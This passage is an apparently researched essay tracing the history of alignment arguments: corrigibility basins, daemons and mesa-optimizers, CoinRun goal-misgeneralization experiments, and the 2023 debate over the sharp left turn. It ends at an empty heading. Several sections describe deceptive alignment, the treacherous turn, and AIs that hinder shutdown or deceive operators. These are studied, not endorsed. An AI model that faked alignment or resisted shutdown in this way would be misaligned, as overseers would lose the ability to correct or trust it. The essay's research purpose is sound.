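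Neither page shows a date in its text, but both belong to a site whose front page, Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), dates from 30 March 2015. The front page's log also helps date other pages, because Arbital gave each page a short identifier, apparently in order of creation. A page with the identifier 1sm existed by 30 January 2016, and 3yw and 43m first appear a week apart that June. *Correlated coverage* appears to have the earlier identifier 1d6, which would place its creation before the end of January 2016.

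Some of the text on a page may be newer than the page's creation date. The front page had reached its 33rd version by August 2016. *Context disaster* was also rewritten, since its introductions list three kinds of failure, a later passage gives only two, and Yudkowsky's reminders to himself are still in the text. The phrases about fixpoints and the example about electrons belong to the version with three kinds, which is probably the newer one. The date in the electron example is arbitrary, and writers tend to pick arbitrary dates close to the present, so Yudkowsky was probably writing around 2016.

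Both texts therefore most likely date from 2015 or 2016, but this is an inference. Users were still proposing edits to the front page in September 2019, and only a page's own log could prove when a particular sentence appeared. The next best evidence is quotation by another writer, which exists for a related claim. On 10 June 2017 Christiano quoted an Arbital article on corrigibility in which Yudkowsky warned that an AI might seem corrigible "in its infrahuman phase" and develop extreme behaviour later. So a version of parts 3 and 7 was on the site by that day, but the quotation does not date the contrast between beliefs and values.

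### Christiano's basin of attraction

Christiano quoted the warning in order to disagree with it. His essay "Corrigibility" applies the word broadly, to an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argued that developers don't need to make an AI perfectly corrigible, because a roughly corrigible AI will help make itself more corrigible.

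His argument concerns what he called act-based agents, which follow their overseer's short-term preferences and do not pursue a long-term goal of their own. An overseer's short-term preferences include wanting the AI to stop when somebody presses the off switch, so an AI that predicts those preferences well will stop. Christiano thought such predictions were fairly easy. In his view, recognizing that a proposed action would mislead someone is easier than inventing a clever deception. He also expected mistakes of this kind to become rarer as an AI became more intelligent, and he concluded that developers could gather much of the evidence from weaker systems long in advance. (Beren Millidge went further in 2024 and argued that alignment generalizes better than capabilities do.)

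Christiano then considered what happens when an AI helps design its successor. An ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so any error in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent builds successors that share the overseer's preferences, because it knows the overseer would want them represented more accurately, even if it does not yet know exactly what they are. If an AI's idea of those preferences is 10% wrong and each redesign halves the error, the error is 1.25% after three redesigns, while an agent that protects its existing goal is still 10% wrong.

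In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends at the same fixed point. Christiano believed corrigibility had a broad basin. He compared the AI's development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. *Correlated coverage* and Christiano's essay can both be right about fixed points, because values may have many, as Yudkowsky thought, and the one developers want may still attract AIs from a wide area around it. The disagreement is over how wide that area is, whether training will place an AI inside it, and whether the AI will stay there as it becomes more capable.

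Soares's attractor well is the same image as Christiano's ravine. In June 2022, Soares wrote that alignment has no such well, which contradicted Christiano's public claim from five years earlier. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's reasoning and considers whether it extends from corrigibility to human values. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them. Corrigibility matters to that process because an AI without it has reasons to interfere.

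Christiano wrote that his essay mostly applied to situations like those in training, and he set aside whether the AI's predictions would stay reliable elsewhere. His best hope for that problem was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. Since a sharp left turn takes an AI far outside its training, the essay does not directly answer part 4. Christiano disputed the claim that nothing draws an AI towards alignment, but he conceded that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures on unfamiliar inputs.

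Christiano thought Yudkowsky's hope for a simple core of corrigibility resembled his own belief that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn, but they disagreed about whether people must be able to write the core down. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough to formalize and check, because a more intelligent AI might reconsider a learned one and draw extreme conclusions from it. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasoned, so it would not be a separate principle for the AI to reconsider. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a clean definition of corrigibility exists that would also be useful for analysing AI systems.

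### The exchange of 2018

On 16 March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal", and the published version includes Christiano's replies. Capability amplification is a plan for making an AI more capable while keeping it aligned. Developers start with a weak agent they trust, combine many copies of it into a more capable group, and train a new agent to imitate the group. They then repeat the process with the new agent, and the plan works only if every round preserves alignment.

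Yudkowsky's first objection was that a group of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He borrowed Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The system can answer questions in Chinese, but the person inside does not understand the questions and so cannot influence the answers. Yudkowsky argued that good people carrying out the separate steps of a powerful program would be just as unable to make it good. Christiano agreed that aligned parts were not enough. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimization, and he planned to combine agents in ways that avoided them.

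Yudkowsky also asked what would keep such a system on course from one round to the next. In AlphaGo, the rules of the game decide who has won, so there is always an outside check on whether the program has improved. He then imagined a Go program without that check, trained to reproduce the opinions it would reach by thinking for longer. If longer thinking does not improve the program's play without limit, copying those opinions will not either. He wrote that such a system can be checked only against "whatever opinion it converges to". Christiano answered that people who think for long enough will converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. This dispute is about attractors, but it does not separate skill from values as item 21 does, because the program's skill also stalls in Yudkowsky's example.

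Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem makes the contrast in part 4 clearer. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether that is all it does, or whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Training can reward the visible result, but no simple formula penalizes every hidden side effect. A team that ignores the problem can therefore build a capable system sooner than a team that tries to solve it. Yudkowsky thought difficulties like this could plausibly add two years to a careful project.

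An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, since it would have no properties the person lacked. But Yudkowsky considered exact imitation harder than outperforming the person. For example, a program that could beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. An AI able to imitate people that closely might already be dangerous, so developers would first need some other way to trust it. An imitation only good enough to fool an observer could have any property the observer could not detect.

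Christiano accepted that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He proposed having a more capable system oversee each new agent, with access to the agent's internal workings, and searching for the situations in which the agent was most likely to behave badly. He thought both tasks were hard, and said that if Yudkowsky could show either was impossible, he would largely accept that his own approach was doomed. But he saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism about them, and he thought the research MIRI preferred would run into the same difficulties. The two also disagreed about whether small agents could combine to do advanced thinking, and Christiano suggested running experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed.

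## 2016 to 2022: Trained systems that keep their skills and lose their objective

In 2007 Yudkowsky explained why natural selection produced people who care about things other than fitness, but he did not argue that training an AI resembles natural selection. Between about 2016 and 2019, he and other researchers made that argument. They also described the failure central to the 2022 argument, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but its objective does not. Experimenters then produced small examples of this failure in video games.

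### Humans as daemons

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* begins with the claim that enough optimization pressure can turn a system into an optimizer. In its example, people's goals went together with reproduction until they began to create and share ideas. Their abilities then grew so fast that their context changed, and their goals no longer tracked reproduction reliably. An optimizer that arises this way is a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection.

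This account combines three parts of the 2022 argument: a rapid gain in ability (part 1), goals that depart from their original target in the same step (part 3), and human evolution as the precedent (part 6). Yudkowsky's 2007 posts had explained the change in human goals, and his 2013 paper had estimated the growth in human ability. The Arbital page presents the growth in ability as the cause of the change in goals.

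The page resembles the 2022 argument less when it turns to AI. It is mainly about an AGI that already works and heavily optimizes something inside itself. A daemon might suddenly take over such an AGI and pursue, for example, something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. In this case the AGI corresponds to natural selection, whereas in the 2022 argument the developers' training process does.

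Still, the page applies its advice wherever someone uses optimization pressure, and it lists four conditions, each enough for safety on its own. The pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, which seemed true of every system at the time. The range of possible results could be too limited to include one, as with a three-layer neural network of fewer than a trillion neurons. The AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid it, or it could create only subsystems that share all its goals and safety properties.

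A daemon is therefore a danger to rule out, though the page does not predict that one will appear. Its view of a daemon's likely goals is more pessimistic. Humans turned out more humane than natural selection, but according to the page, this is no reason to expect humane goals from a daemon that an AGI produced.

The Arbital page has no date. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* says it appeared "probably in 2016" and lists two posts about daemons that Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote in February 2017. Those posts show that the term was in use by 11 February 2017, but not when individual sentences on the Arbital page were written.

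### Who first compared training with evolution

An earlier candidate is a message that Wei Dai sent on 31 December 2003 to SL4, the mailing list where Yudkowsky argued with Hibbard. It began "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" Dai later republished it in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* and judged that all but its last paragraph had aged well. The message was unusual because writers before 2008 generally used the fact that humans pursue goals other than genetic fitness to explain people rather than to forecast AI.

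Dai thinks that MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016. He recalls that his message went mostly unnoticed, that he forgot it himself, and that the subject seemed new to him when it came up at a MIRI workshop. This is only one person's memory, and Yudkowsky may have read the message, since he was posting to the same list in 2003.

Others made the comparison for different purposes. Hibbard used it in 2006 to show that reinforcement learning can produce intelligence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) credits Singh and colleagues with an analogy between evolution and reinforcement learning in 2010. Singh and colleagues saw substitute goals as useful, observing that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if its trainers reward a substitute, much as evolution rewarded eating and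 not only reproduction.

Christiano connected daemons with machine learning in an essay on worst-case performance. According to LessWrong Wiki, he considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible if the facts turned out badly. By 14 May 2018, a forum post, *Open question*, had also asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a daemon.

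*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) states the comparison with gradient descent more directly than any of the other texts. Hubinger and colleagues treat gradient descent as the usual outer optimizer in machine learning and evolution as a biological example of the same relationship. They present this as a development of existing work on daemons, so the comparison probably did not originate with their paper.

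### Base objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger and colleagues chose the term "mesa-optimizer" to replace "daemon", which they thought misleading because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the system sound like a person. They said "mesa" was the Greek word for "below". LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* lists "optimization daemons" as an earlier name for the concept.

They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The person who designed the cap by considering different shapes is an optimizer. Training optimizes an ordinary image classifier, but the classifier, like the bottle cap, usually does no optimizing of its own.

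The paper's base optimizer and mesa-optimizer correspond to the outer and inner optimizers of the 2022 argument. The base optimizer selects systems by their score on a base objective, which programmers write. A mesa-optimizer has what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the training process found that led to good performance.

Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. The programmers may choose a base objective that does not match what they want, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. Or they may choose a suitable base objective and still get a system that has learned a different one, which is a failure of *inner alignment*.

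A system is robustly aligned if its learned objective agrees with the base objective in all kinds of situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data. Outside that data, a pseudo-aligned system could competently pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues write that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective scores it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. The table compares this objective with another that gives 1 for reaching anything red.

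| What the agent reaches | Present in training | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A grey wall | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A blue door | No | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door | No | 0 | 1 |

Yudkowsky described this ambiguity in 2008 with the example of smiles and molecular smiley faces. The maze example separates skill from goal more cleanly, since an agent uses the same ability to navigate whether it goes to a blue door or to some other red object. Hubinger and colleagues add in a note that the agent might also fail to find its way at all.

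The worst case in the paper is *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system has learned what the base objective is but pursues it only as a means to some other end, so it behaves as if it were aligned. Bostrom's treacherous turn has the same structure, but he said little about how the AI acquired its aims. Hubinger and colleagues present deceptive alignment as something training could produce.

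Hubinger and colleagues discuss evolution only briefly. They say that plants follow rules that selection prepared in advance, while people search for plans of their own and so can build computers and decide not to have children. They offer this only as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they say in a note that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

### When training favours a learned optimizer

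The paper's more careful argument concerns the conditions under which training would produce a system that searches. Suppose the world contains *N* different kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different policy. The training process has a fixed amount of optimization to spend, *P*, measured in bits (one bit halves the number of remaining options). It can spend this on preparing a response to each situation, or on building a system that can itself do *x* bits of optimization in whatever situation it meets. Building such a system costs *f*(*x*). The total optimization applied to each situation is then

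(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Preparation has to be shared among *N* situations, but the system can use its full search in each one. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With two situations, the best value of *x* is 1, and nearly all of the 500.5 bits applied to each come from preparation. With 20 situations, the best value is 10, out of a total of 55 bits for each. With 60, it is 30 out of about 31.7 bits, so almost all of them come from the system's own search.

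Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but conclude that varied environments create a "pull towards mesa-optimization", which resembles Soares's pull towards general competence. The 2019 paper therefore contains much of one half of part 4, though it describes a pull towards search and Yudkowsky wrote about a pull towards accurate beliefs.

A preference for short descriptions has a similar effect. A list of every turn in a very long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training process that favours simple programs might find the general procedure even if it uses only one maze. A penalty on running time would have the opposite effect, because it favours stored answers over search.

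The analogy with evolution is imperfect in one way that favours machine learning. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers directly, so it does not create the same pressure. If compactness encourages search, this pressure pushed evolution towards producing optimizers in a way that ordinary training does not.

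Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the problem of misaligned optimizers might turn out to be easy or very difficult, and that no system in 2019 produced a dangerous one. They did not claim that such optimizers were the default. The argument also does not require a sudden leap in capability, since the maze agent fails when someone changes the colour of the doors, however slowly it learned to navigate.

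Readers of Yudkowsky's 2022 list disagreed about how much the paper had added to his earlier ideas. One commenter, replying to one of the paper's authors, praised it but recalled that somebody had prompted its writing. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky was relieved someone had made "demons" palatable enough to publish, but didn't feel he had learned anything new. This guess fits the paper's account of its background, since MIRI supported the research and the paper set out to replace the earlier framework. But the paper's definitions and its argument about varied environments go well beyond the Arbital page, so "palatable" understates the difference.

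### Two kinds of robustness

Two months later, Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, published *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short note on an idea the paper had not included. He observed that people usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in unfamiliar situations, and proposed measuring it along two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment.

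A system that scores badly in a new situation may have broken down, or it may be pursuing the wrong objective as skillfully as before. Mikulik thought the second failure was generally more dangerous. For example, if the system's skills extend to situations in which people try to shut it down, it might hinder them. On this view, making a system more robust is not always an improvement, because it could be better for a system to become confused in a strange situation than to pursue the wrong objective competently.

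Mikulik admitted he had no obvious way to measure either axis. A commenter proposed inferring an objective from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system on that objective, and counting the training steps it needs to perform as well as the original. A large number would indicate that the original had kept a skill that is hard to acquire.

Another reader doubted that behaviour can be divided into skill and objective at all. A robot that plans badly, for instance, looks like a perfect planner with strange preferences. The reply was that people have more information than behaviour alone, and that a little more training can often show whether a system lacked the ability.

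The same exchange includes a remark much closer to the 2022 argument. Its writer expected that as systems grow, capability failures would disappear and alignment failures would get worse. However, another comment in the exchange links to a 2021 paper, so the remark is probably not from before 2020.

The note has the closest wording before 2020 to the claim that capabilities generalize and alignment does not, but its argument is not the closest. The table compares it with the other texts on two points that distinguish the 2022 claim from a general warning.

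| Text | Is the failure possible or the default? | Is there a sudden leap? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbital on daemons | Developers must rule it out; if a daemon arises, there is no reason to expect humane goals | Yes, in the human example; the AI example is an abrupt takeover from inside |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Possible, with unknown frequency | No |
| Mikulik | Possible, as one of two kinds of failure | No |
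| Soares in 2022 | The default | Yes |

Mikulik's two axes allow every combination, including a system that keeps the right objective and loses its skill. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that skill would generalize further than alignment, but Mikulik did not offer the reason they needed to support this. Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and values on Arbital came closer to giving one, and the Arbital page on daemons came closer to linking the failure to a leap in capability.

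### CoinRun and the first experiments

In 2019 the danger was hypothetical, and Hubinger and colleagues believed that producing a learned optimizer in an existing system would require an artificial setup. The simpler claim that a trained agent can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal proved easier to test.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced a suitable game, CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and a computer generates as many different levels as the researchers need. Its designers wanted to know whether agents could play levels they had never seen. Because the coin always lay at the end, success on those levels did not show whether an agent was looking for the coin or just going right.

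Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had received rewards only for the coin, so a mistake in the reward doesn't explain this behavior.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and doing so in more levels helped further. Even agents that never saw a moved coin in training missed it somewhat less often than an agent that ignored coins would have, so "go right" describes most of their behavior but not all of it.

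The CoinRun agents also learned more than one wrong goal. Each agent has a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave a higher value to staying there.

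They built three other tests:

- In mazes where a piece of cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner after the cheese had moved.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless.

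The yellow gem is the weakest of these examples, because "yellow" is as reasonable a guess at the objective as "line". The keys are the closest to the story about evolution. In the old environment, the agent collected them as a means to a reward, and it kept collecting them where that no longer helped.

Langosco and colleagues also offered a way to tell whether a failing agent is skillfully pursuing the wrong goal or has broken down. They calculate how probable the agent's path is if it is seeking some goal, and how probable the path is if it is running an arbitrary program. If the reward is low but the goal-seeking explanation is more probable, they call the result *goal misgeneralization*. In a simple grid, an agent that travelled to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got lost had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes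 impractical in larger environments.

The paper's first public version dates from May 2021, a year before the sharp left turn argument of 2022. It used the name "objective robustness failure", as does *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey. The formal definition and one of the maze experiments were added in the 2022 conference version, so they are not evidence from 2021.

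Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can move right out of simple habit, without any internal search, and its behavior would look the same either way. Their results support the claim that a wrong goal can survive training but do not confirm the 2019 account of where such goals come from.

The results also suggest that the effect of varied training depends on what varies. In the 2019 model, more variety makes a learned optimizer more likely. In CoinRun, agents trained on varied level layouts learned to play well but did not learn the right goal. Varying the coin's position improved the goal they learned. Developers can add this second kind of variety if they know which features of training happen to coincide. Yudkowsky doubted in 2008 that people could think of most such cases in advance, and the CoinRun experiments are too simple to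 test whether he was right.

A later experiment tried to remove the need for labelled examples. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin after the usual training with the coin on the right and further learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved. Langosco and colleagues had mostly tested agents that had never seen such levels. The result suggests that unlabelled experience of a new situation can help correct a goal, provided the system gets that experience before a mistake causes serious harm.

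### From video games to language models

In October 2022, four months after Soares's post, Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Krakovna, who had led the effort to refine Soares's argument that summer, was a co-author.

They also required that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. They count an ability as present if a little tuning brings it out. If the ability is missing, the failure is one of skill. Their definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the system to contain a goal or want anything.

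One experiment used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its prompt contained ten sample arithmetic conversations in which the model had to ask for the values of two unknown quantities before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. It had apparently learned a rule to ask at least one question, although the prompt included an instruction to answer once it had all the values.

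In another experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, though it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Because the agent lost its skill in this second test, the experiment does not show that skills generally transfer to new situations better than goals do.

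Standing still in that world would have earned about zero, while following the wrong partner earned a large negative reward. This supports Mikulik's point that a competent failure can be worse than a breakdown.

### Experiments without a leap

In nearly all these tests, the experimenters changed the agent's surroundings but not its abilities, so the tests did not include the leap in ability that Soares predicted. The CoinRun agent, for example, was no better at jumping when the coin moved. Small experiments can show that an agent with a perfect training record could have any of several goals, which supports part 7 for that kind of system. But they cannot measure how likely the failure is in a more general AI, or whether it would come suddenly.

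In the experiment closest to Soares's story, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left, so the best policy was to cut fewer when they became scarce. At first the agent was clumsy and the world usually had its full ten trees, so every improvement in chopping brought more reward. Once the agent was skilled, its own progress created an unfamiliar situation in which trees were scarce. It cleared the forest in most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time.

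The agent eventually learned to leave enough trees standing, but only because trees could slowly regrow from bare ground. When Shah and colleagues removed that regrowth, the trees died out for good. The agent also gained its skill through ordinary practice at a single task. In Soares's scenario, further training could not be relied on to bring about a recovery even if the damage were reversible, because the system would by then be deceiving its operators and avoiding shutdown, neither of which the tree-chopping agent could do.

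## 2022 to 2026: The dispute over what human evolution shows

In 2022 Soares used human evolution as evidence both that an AI's abilities could increase suddenly and that its goals would not keep up with them. Critics made different arguments against each use, and a reader can accept one use and reject the other.

### Learning that died with each generation

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, published "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" on 11 April 2023. He accepted that humans had made a leap but attributed it to a peculiarity of evolution. An animal's brain makes billions of small adjustments during its life, but almost everything it learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those slowly. Humans escaped this limit when culture began to preserve part of what each generation learned.

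Pope estimated that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumed that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for every round of natural selection. He then assumed that only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture, which leaves about 120,000 brain updates per round.

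The estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as a whole round of selection, and Pope thought it was probably worth more. The result also depends directly on the fraction of learning from these updates that survives, which nobody has measured. If only one part in ten million survived, culture would be about 120 times faster. The figure of 100,000 is therefore less certain than the broader claim that culture is much faster.

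Pope saw no comparable waste in AI development. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering their learning would add little. Developers also put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of small runs whose results they delete.

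Pope argued that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to do three strange things: create an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compared this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars from that.

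Pope still thought AI could advance quickly, either by doing AI research or by collecting its own training data, but he expected alignment methods to keep working. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent improvements in capability. He predicted no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs and urged researchers to test this. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which researchers might have to rebuild for a new design.

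### How well does anyone understand the human leap?

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the prize prompted two replies. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argued that Pope's own account of culture supports the comparison. He likened an AI that improves AI research to people working out how to teach others, and an AI that collects its own training data to parents preparing lessons for their children. He expected progress to accelerate by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies.

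Pope replied that a fast takeoff is not yet a sharp left turn, because a sharp left turn also requires existing alignment to fail. The correction is fair, since part 1 of the 2022 argument does not imply part 3. Mowshowitz had a stronger case about the 88 pairs, because all the improvements Pope listed came from models of broadly similar ability and so provide little evidence about a much larger jump.

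Mowshowitz also rejected the word "no" in Pope's title. He asked readers to imagine a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who saw that history would think a sharp left turn in AI less likely, so the actual history must make one at least slightly more likely.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's reply, Pope stated his view in terms of probability. A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that general features of optimization cause leaps like the human one. If the human leap was almost certain with those features and almost impossible without them, learning about it should raise that estimate to nearly 100%. Pope thought the leap was almost certain either way, because culture would have caused it, so the estimate should stay at 20%. He considered Mowshowitz's imaginary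 history close to impossible.

Mowshowitz's reasoning is sound unless Pope is right to be nearly certain about the cause. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued in the second reply that nobody understands human prehistory well enough to be that certain. Animals had many ways besides genes of passing something to their offspring, including teaching, imitation, hormones and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Kulveit emphasized mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. If evolution had already built such a large channel for imitation, he found it odd that a huge advantage from using it would have remained unexploited.

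He suggested that the turning point came when ideas began to spread faster than they died out. If 100 people know a trick and each round of copying produces 0.9 new learners per person, about 12 people learn it in the 20th round. With 1.1 new learners per person, about 673 do. Once ideas spread this way, many people are collectively searching for useful ones, and the search continues after they die. People could have discovered fire, language and trade quickly through such a search, even if no individual had become much better at learning from a parent.

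Kulveit illustrated the difference by imagining that reciting one exact string of 128 bits gave an ancestor a 50% fitness advantage. The ancestor could have had ample capacity to teach the string long before anyone found it by chance, and progress would then have been abrupt. Since nobody knows whether real history was like this, he thought Pope could not rule out a similar discontinuity in AI.

One reader called the list of channels a nitpick. Beaver dams do not accumulate improvements over many generations, and imitating a technique does not teach why it works. Pope could say that animals passed on some learning but did not keep improving it, and most of his argument would still hold. Kulveit's point about ignorance is harder to answer, but it doesn't support Soares's use of human evolution as a precedent. An event that nobody understands is also weak evidence for a leap in AI, and Kulveit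 distrusted strong conclusions from human evolution.

### Learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies neuroscience, agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he argued that Pope had explained only how people transmit ideas, and that progress also requires them to select the good ideas and build on those without any fixed limit.

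His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They receive no new data but come out knowing more mathematics. DeepMind's program AlphaZero improved at chess in a similar way, because it could use the rules to identify checkmate. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can provide similar feedback to an AI learning mathematics. People built mathematics without such a program by judging whether ideas made sense together. They use the same judgement in law and military strategy, where no automatic checker exists.

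Pope had described a simpler version of this process, in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the best, the developers train the model on those, and the cycle repeats. He thought it worked unusually well for board games and proofs because they have reliable judges. In most other fields, he expected the judge's scores to eventually stop reflecting quality. Byrnes replied that people's judgement improves with practice even where nobody can give them the right answers.

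Byrnes thought that the models available to the public in January 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because they could revise an idea within a conversation but not permanently. He expected later systems to learn autonomously in any field. He guessed that the change would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years. He also warned that his description of current models could soon be out of date. A reader of the debate later asked whether the trend towards models that reason in long written chains had made the comparison with evolution more plausible again, since such reasoning adds a second level of optimization.

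Byrnes kept the forecast of large gains but based it on a different argument. He argued that humans show a brain can learn open-endedly without an outside judge. In his view, the speed of the change from chimpanzees to humans is little evidence of how quickly developers will move from AI systems that cannot learn this way to systems that can.

### Do people pursue fitness?

In October 2022, Soares reported objections to his claim that humans do not maximize inclusive genetic fitness, and replied in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* with several thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. A fitness maximizer would accept. In a harsher version, they offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Soares also asked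 whether parents would stop caring about their children if the children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes.

In a comment on Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that she knew people who based every major decision on the number and quality of their children. She added that birth control was too recent for evolution to have adjusted to it. She expected that in a few generations most people would descend from those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive.

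Ben Pace answered that a woman who maximized fitness would have her eggs removed and pay other women to bear the children. He suspected that some women could have tens of thousands of children this way. Rob Bensinger asked whether the best strategy might be to raise many poor children with few options, and pointed out that a fitness maximizer would not find the idea repellent. Tekofsky replied that social punishment and inborn fears limit what people can do, and that she had meant people who maximize fitness as well as they can within those limits. She developed this view in *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, then marked the essay as deprecated and said she no longer endorsed it.

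The narrow claim therefore held up in the exchange. It was not new, since Tooby and Cosmides had rejected fitness maximization as a description of organisms in 1992. Soares distinguished it from the more controversial claim that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value fitness would produce a bad future. He supported the second claim by arguing that the best options for different goals tend to differ widely at the extremes, so a small mismatch in training would grow once the AI had many more options.

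He also conceded that evolution cannot want anything, but this did not reassure him. He thought people would not care much even if evolution did object to their behaviour, and that an AI might likewise decide that human wishes were too incoherent to count.

### Two levels of optimization

Pope made an earlier objection in the comments on the same post. Natural selection could change how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but each person's values form during that person's life, and selection cannot change them directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that came to value it. Pope compared this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off. By contrast, gradient descent adjusts an AI's values and thinking directly, and the AI will presumably have a concept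 of human values during training.

James Payor replied that gradient descent also has no separate values component to work on. It makes whatever small changes improve the results, regardless of how the system achieves them. He also thought that our ancestors did have concepts close to fitness, such as the power of one's family. Pope answered that a close concept is not enough, because what matters is whether people come to value fitness in situations as unfamiliar as donating to a sperm bank. He added that effects on fitness take so long to appear that they make a very poor training signal for a single brain.

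In his 2023 essay, Pope sharpened this objection. Soares's story requires a system to train in one environment and then behave differently in another. But a modern child has never lived on the savanna and learns from modern surroundings. Ancestral and modern people therefore resemble two copies of a system trained on different data, and it would not be surprising if those copies acquired different values.

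This is a serious problem for evolution as a precedent for part 3, in which one AI has a good record and then loses its alignment, because no individual human went through that change. It is less of a problem for part 4, because Payor's point still holds. A process that rewards results can leave the goal behind them undetermined, whether it works on one level or two. Mowshowitz also found the picture of separate copies little reassurance, since AI companies will keep training new and more capable systems on new data by new methods.

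### Was fitness ever the target?

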